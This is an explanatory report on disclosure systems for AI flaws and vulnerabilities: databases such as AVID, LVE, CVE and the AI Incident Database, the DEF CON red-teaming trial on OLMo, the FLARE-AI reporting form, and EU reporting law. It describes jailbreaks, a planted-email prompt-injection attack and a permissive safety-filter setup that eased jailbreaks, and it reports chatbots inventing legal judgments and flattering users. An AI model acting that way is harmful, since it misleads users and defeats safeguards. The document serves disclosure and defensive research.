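| LVE | Repeatable test | 1 LVE with 2 model folders and 60 instances | 40 instances in model A's folder, 20 in model B's |
| AI Incident Database | Event | 3 reports marked as issues, no incident | None |
| CVE | Vulnerability in a product | 2 CVE records, or none if the vendors exclude jailbreaks | 2 references in model A's record, 1 in model B's |

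AVID would probably create two vulnerabilities because it has separate entries for gender bias in two models. The LVE row assumes that all three finders record every try and that their prompts fit one template. If both are true, LVE is the only one of these databases that groups the technique across both vendors, much like CERT/CC's note on the two systemic jailbreaks.

If a criminal later used the technique to harm somebody, the AI Incident Database would add an incident and attach every article about it. Nothing in the other databases would need to change.

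### Splitting and merging

Suppose Ben finds that his prompt worked because of an odd encoding he had added and works equally well without Ana's technique. Under AVID's original design, a curator would create a new vulnerability from Ben's report and remove the old link. The report, including its date and 2 successes in 20, would not change. In LVE, a contributor would move Ben's 20 instances into a new LVE with its own template, and the repository's history would show the earlier arrangement.

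A CVE split is more disruptive. The CNA would assign a new ID to Ben's finding, move his reference to the new entry and rewrite the old description. Customers who had already checked off the old ID would have to notice that it no longer covers Ben's finding.

Model B might instead be model A under another name. An AVID curator would then link Chloe's report to model A's vulnerability, the step that the "ingest" function didn't support. LVE partly covers this case by letting contributors supply a file that matches Microsoft Azure's names for models with OpenAI's. For CVE records, the CNA would normally keep one ID and mark the other as rejected.

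When editors of the AI Incident Database merge two incidents, they redirect the old number to the surviving record so that old citations still work. Merging two names in the database's shared list of companies and systems is riskier. Atherton and McGregor warn that editors can't undo such a merge through the ordinary interface, and that similar names don't prove that two entries are the same company or system. Similar wording doesn't prove that two jailbreaks are the same, either.

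The editors can keep one incident for a whole campaign as well as separate incidents for the events within it, provided both are useful and the evidence supports them. A vulnerability database could do the same for an attack like IDEsaster, with one record for the shared attack chain and one for each affected product.

### Upkeep and searching

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes AI incident databases, including AVID and the AI Incident Database, as relying mainly on reports from the public, volunteers who enter data, and inconsistent donations.

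AVID plans a new release every week or two. It also has a tool that drafts a report from a single URL, because early contributors disliked filling in long forms. This should bring in more reports, but it doesn't help anybody group them.

LVE looks abandoned. Its repository last changed on 12 March 2024 and has 19 open issues, according to Good First Issue's *lve-org/lve* page. LVE's recorded instances are therefore of little use to someone choosing a model today, although anyone could still rerun the tests on a current one.

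The AI Incident Database is in better condition, with a new edition of its editors' guide dated 1 October 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all its records have the basic fields, such as the date, the system and the organisation that used it. Contributors inconsistently fill in the optional fields for classifying harms and technical causes. A user can search fairly reliably for incidents involving a particular company, but a search for a particular cause would miss many.

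Searches of AVID can also fail simply because a report's fields don't name the affected product. The text of report 1433 describes a SQL injection in LlamaIndex, but AVID's page lists both the developer and the system as "n/a". A program that searched those two fields for LlamaIndex would not find the report.

A hospital that uses model A mostly wants to know whether Ana's technique still works on that model. In AVID, its staff could look up the name of the tactic or the garak test and compare the dates by hand. With LVE, they would have to run the test themselves. The CVE catalogue would probably have no entry, because the largest vendors exclude jailbreaks. Machine-readable reports like FLARE-AI's could fill in more of the missing fields, but a person would still have to decide which reports belong together.

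## Should people report flaws instead of vulnerabilities?

Lawyers in two cases filed court briefs citing judgments that a chatbot had invented. The false citations harmed their clients and the courts, but nobody had attacked anything, so the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability doesn't cover them. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) use these cases to ask whether such errors are part of a known failure rate or a deeper problem that somebody should disclose. Since 2024, several overlapping groups of researchers have proposed that people report *flaws*, a broader unit that includes failures without an attacker.

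### Comparing a model with its documentation

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is what the developer built the model to do, and scope is the limit of its intended use. The developer states both in a model card, a public document about the model. The card can also list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, and these don't count as flaws.

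One of their examples is a malware detector whose model card states that it will miss no more than one malicious file in ten for any customer with over 100 devices. If such a customer has 1,000 malicious files and the detector misses 100, it is performing as stated. If it misses 300, the customer has found a flaw. A single missed file isn't enough to show one. The stated rate provides a threshold, which the CVE rule on imperfect detection lacks.

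Some outputs are unacceptable even once, so not every flaw needs a rate. A finder can submit a single example, the output that the model should not have given, and an argument that this output contradicts the card. The vendor first checks whether the examples support the claim and then whether the card covers it. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor wouldn't show the finder. Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to store the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions.

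A vendor could avoid most reports by promising very little. The proposed remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the vendor didn't plan for it. Cattell and colleagues don't specify how many people are enough. Outsiders rarely know how many people use a chatbot for tax advice, for example, so the vendor would probably have to supply the figure, even though a high one would add to its obligations.

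### A standard report and a coordination centre

In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues made a wider proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects.

The same failure can be a flaw under one definition but not the other. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and its card never mentions medicine. For Cattell and colleagues, this is a flaw only if medical questions are in scope or common enough to count. Under the 2025 definition, it is a flaw if the vendor has an implicit policy against endangering users, as nearly every vendor presumably does. The broader definition covers more failures, but the finder and the vendor may no longer have a document they can use to settle a disagreement.

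Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the standard report. It records:

- the system
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient set priorities
- for flaws in a model's outputs, statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result

Many vendors' terms of service prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which can deter researchers. Longpre and Appel want vendors to publish rules of engagement and promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. They also want vendors to pay bounties for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones.

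A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports this idea and describes how subscriptions could work. Meta, for instance, could receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. The researcher with 40 prompts could file one report instead of finding four separate channels. The centre would also set the disclosure period for sensitive flaws, which might avoid the uneven notice that vendors got before CERT/CC published its jailbreak note. It would still have to decide whether her file contained one flaw, three or twelve.

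Cohen and Sherrets, two of the co-authors, support the plan on behalf of HackerOne in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. HackerOne would probably get more bounty programmes to run if vendors adopted the plan.

### The trial at DEF CON

The public test that Cattell's group had planned for their framework took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened requests and answers for harmful content. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

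A report had to show that a problem was significant, that the evidence supported it and that it contradicted the card. AI Village hosted the event, and its guide, *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, says more simply that the panel pays if a report leads it to change the documentation.

One bad answer was usually not enough evidence. If a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a participant needs about 100 guesses on average to find a failure, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Showing where the system fails systematically is harder.

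Most participants were used to ordinary security bugs, where one working exploit is enough, and many sent single jailbreaks. The panel returned most submissions at the first stage of review. After half a day of judging, it raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card. It then reviewed the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, the panel then stopped paying $50 for them and required evidence of a more general failure.

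Before these changes, the researcher's 40 prompts would have earned $2,000 at $50 each. Once jailbreaks no longer qualified for the small bounty, she could have earned $1,500 if each of her three techniques led to a separate change in the model card, or $500 if the panel wrote one sentence covering all three.

Participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports. If no bounty was below $50, the panel paid for at most 148 reports, and the real number is probably much lower because some bounties were $500. One security engineer, who at first sent only single jailbreaks, earned $2,350. That included two $500 bounties for more systematic failures and $1,000 for the best body of work.

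While processing reports, the panel also discovered that it had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports directly or indirectly reflected it. Like the broken filter in front of the 40 prompts, this single configuration choice could produce many apparent failures, and participants could not see it.

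Some of the other problems came from organising the event in three months with four separate pieces of software. Participants had no tool for labelling outputs as safe or unsafe by hand, so they had to describe their judgments in free text. Several submitted arguments that their own data contradicted. The panel could check the arguments because the system recorded every prompt and answer, which also stopped people from reporting only the failures.

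The trial is decent evidence that people with a security background can learn to write statistical flaw reports. One winner, Shea-Blymyer, writes in *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that automated testing was a huge help, although most accepted reports relied on the simpler web interface. The trial is weaker evidence that an online programme would work, since McGregor and colleagues believe the event succeeded only because staff could talk participants through their reports in person. McGregor and colleagues also ran the event they were assessing, and their co-authors include Cattell, Ghosh and Longpre.

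### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, is a working version of the standard report. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three systems allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. Recipients consider it critical to know whether the finder has already made the flaw public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect this information.

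Between June and August 2025, the team consulted the 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them used prototypes to report flaws that they had previously found. The resulting form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the third answer is yes, the form blocks the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. Presumably, a planted-email attack that nobody has used would be a vulnerability, and a tendency to give wrong medical doses would be a hazard if nobody had taken one yet. FLARE-AI defines both vulnerabilities and hazards as conditions that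 may lead to an incident, so in practice the second question separates them.

The finder must fill in only six fields:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the affected system
- the classification of the flaw
- a description
- the categories of impact
- a timestamp

The form has up to 30 fields, but contact details, reproduction steps and statistics are optional. This makes reporting easy, but a finder could submit a complete form without saying how often the problem occurs. Without that information, a vendor would probably fail to reproduce a jailbreak that works twice in 100 tries and close the report.

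The finder can download the finished report or send it to several recipients at once. If the finder names a model, the software adds the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list. It can also convert the report into formats that CERT/CC and AVID use, so the finder doesn't have to enter the same information repeatedly.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage. Sessions with security researchers helped the team find and fix confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but didn't measure either outcome, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. This is unsurprising for a new system, but it means the case for FLARE-AI still depends mostly on how badly the existing forms work.

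### What a broader unit catches

The clearest advantage of reporting flaws is that it covers failures with no attacker. AI Village's guide suggested testing whether OLMo was toxic towards Māori people, who might be missing from existing safety tests, or whether it could plan a scuba dive safely. A security team would usually have no reason to accept a report of either failure, and many vendors' bounty terms exclude harmful or false answers.

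Some flaws also look harmless until many people encounter them. Academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that a chatbot that flatters users may do little harm to any one person but a lot across a society. The form now has separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. The CVSS severity score was not designed to measure harm spread across a society.

I think there is an equally good practical argument for reporting flaws. A finder who sees only a bad answer often can't tell whether it comes from the model, a filter or the code between them. At DEF CON, even the vendor panel learned of the permissive WildGuard setting only by examining the reports. A channel that accepted only vulnerabilities might have rejected those reports as ordinary jailbreaks. Finders can report an observation as a flaw and leave the diagnosis to someone who can see inside the system.

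### More reports, and no rule for counting them

A broader scope also means more work for the vendor. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 submissions to a small scientific peer review. They recommend a reputation system that filters out people whose earlier reports were poor, and quick checks before any full review. These measures would save time, but the reputation system could exclude ordinary users, who are well placed to notice failures that involve no attacker.

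Cattell and colleagues hope to verify reports automatically and expect vendors and finders to settle most disputes without the panel. Automatic checks should work well for a malware detector, where someone can establish whether a file is malicious, but they seem less promising for open-ended answers. McGregor and colleagues write that the automated scoring tools at DEF CON "proved more confusing than useful".

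The 2025 definition of a flaw sets no boundary between one flaw and the next. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested detecting duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording. The team's summary of the major design changes that followed the consultation does not include this suggestion. Comparing reports by meaning might not help much with jailbreaks, since it often misses a shared technique.

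The DEF CON panel came closest to a counting rule by tying each bounty to a change in the documentation. This works well for a simple omission, such as a missing warning about legal advice. For jailbreaks, the count depends on how specifically the vendor describes its weaknesses. A vendor that has already documented that "some jailbreaks work" might not have to pay for a report of another one.

### Who decides what a model should do?

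The online shop clearly did not mean to give its customers' addresses to strangers. People disagree much more about what a chatbot should answer. The DEF CON panel sometimes had to guess why a person might want the information they asked for, since a refusal could be wrong if the purpose was harmless. It also found that certain depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in some places and celebrated in others.

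A card's promises can also conflict. Suppose a card says a moderation model will treat political parties equally and remove abuse. If one party's supporters post more abuse, the model can't remove all of it while removing equal numbers of posts from both sides. Someone could file a flaw report about either the unequal removals or the abuse left up.

Cattell and colleagues would leave such disputes to the independent panel. This stops the vendor from being the only judge of its own product, though it doesn't make the answers objective. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor with nobody qualified to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. That is sensible for a small developer whose model gives medical advice, but a larger one could use the same reasoning to avoid awkward reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that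 their categories reflect particular views of risk that others may dispute.

### When the vendor changes the documentation instead of the model

Another DEF CON participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card implied that legal advice was an acceptable use, so this was a flaw. The panel responded by adding a sentence that ruled it out. The documentation then matched the intended use better, but the change did not make OLMo less likely to invent a judgment.

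McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning greatly reduces the chance that "responsible users" will repeat the lawyers' mistake. The warning may help companies that read the card before building a product, but it probably does much less for a person who just opens a chatbot. McGregor and colleagues also say it remains an open question which flaws a vendor must mitigate.

The CVE rules don't require vendors to repair anything either. But a CVE record lists a product as vulnerable, and adding a sentence to the manual wouldn't normally resolve that. If vendors replaced "vulnerability" with "flaw" everywhere, they could treat a planted-email attack like the legal advice and close the report by warning customers not to connect their email. People should therefore be able to report any flaw, but vendors should still have to identify which reports describe vulnerabilities and repair or mitigate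 those. FLARE-AI's opening questions are a first step in sorting the reports.

### What the law requires companies to report

Neither of the EU's two main reporting laws in this area uses the flaw as its unit. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Before then, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities through an online platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, as ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* explains. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission.

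Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, whether or not an attacker was involved. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

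| | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| What triggers a report | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | A serious incident |
| Who receives it | The national computer security response team and ENISA | The national market surveillance authority |
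| Main deadlines | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours | 2 days for the most urgent cases, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
| Start date | 11 September 2026 | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

ComplexDiscovery (2026) describes who must receive the Cyber Resilience Act notifications, and itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines. The Act's other requirements, including most of its product security rules, follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

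The AI Act dates are less certain. The Commission expected its guidance on Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), but it does not seem to have published a final version. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time to meet the high-risk requirements, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to report serious incidents.

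Each law covers some cases that the other misses. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects women could cause a serious incident under the AI Act even though nobody attacked it. An email assistant would not usually be a high-risk AI system, but if a criminal used the planted email to steal messages, the theft could trigger a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, provided the assistant counts as a product with digital elements. But if the researcher finds either of these problems, or her 40 prompts, before anyone has been harmed, neither provision requires the company to tell the authorities.

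Under the Cyber Resilience Act, how vulnerabilities are counted also affects a manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose criminals use the planted email, the manufacturer reports it, and a week later the criminals get past the new filter with different wording. The manufacturer might only have to update its earlier notification if this is the same vulnerability, but it must send another early warning within 24 hours if it is a new one. Under the AI Act, the reportable unit is the incident, so a single flaw could require many reports.

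FLARE-AI does not produce these legal notifications. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance, and the duty to notify falls on companies rather than outside finders. A finder's report could still start a manufacturer's deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act, which runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. If a finder reports that a flaw has already caused harm and attaches reliable evidence of an attack, the manufacturer may have only 24 hours to send its early warning.
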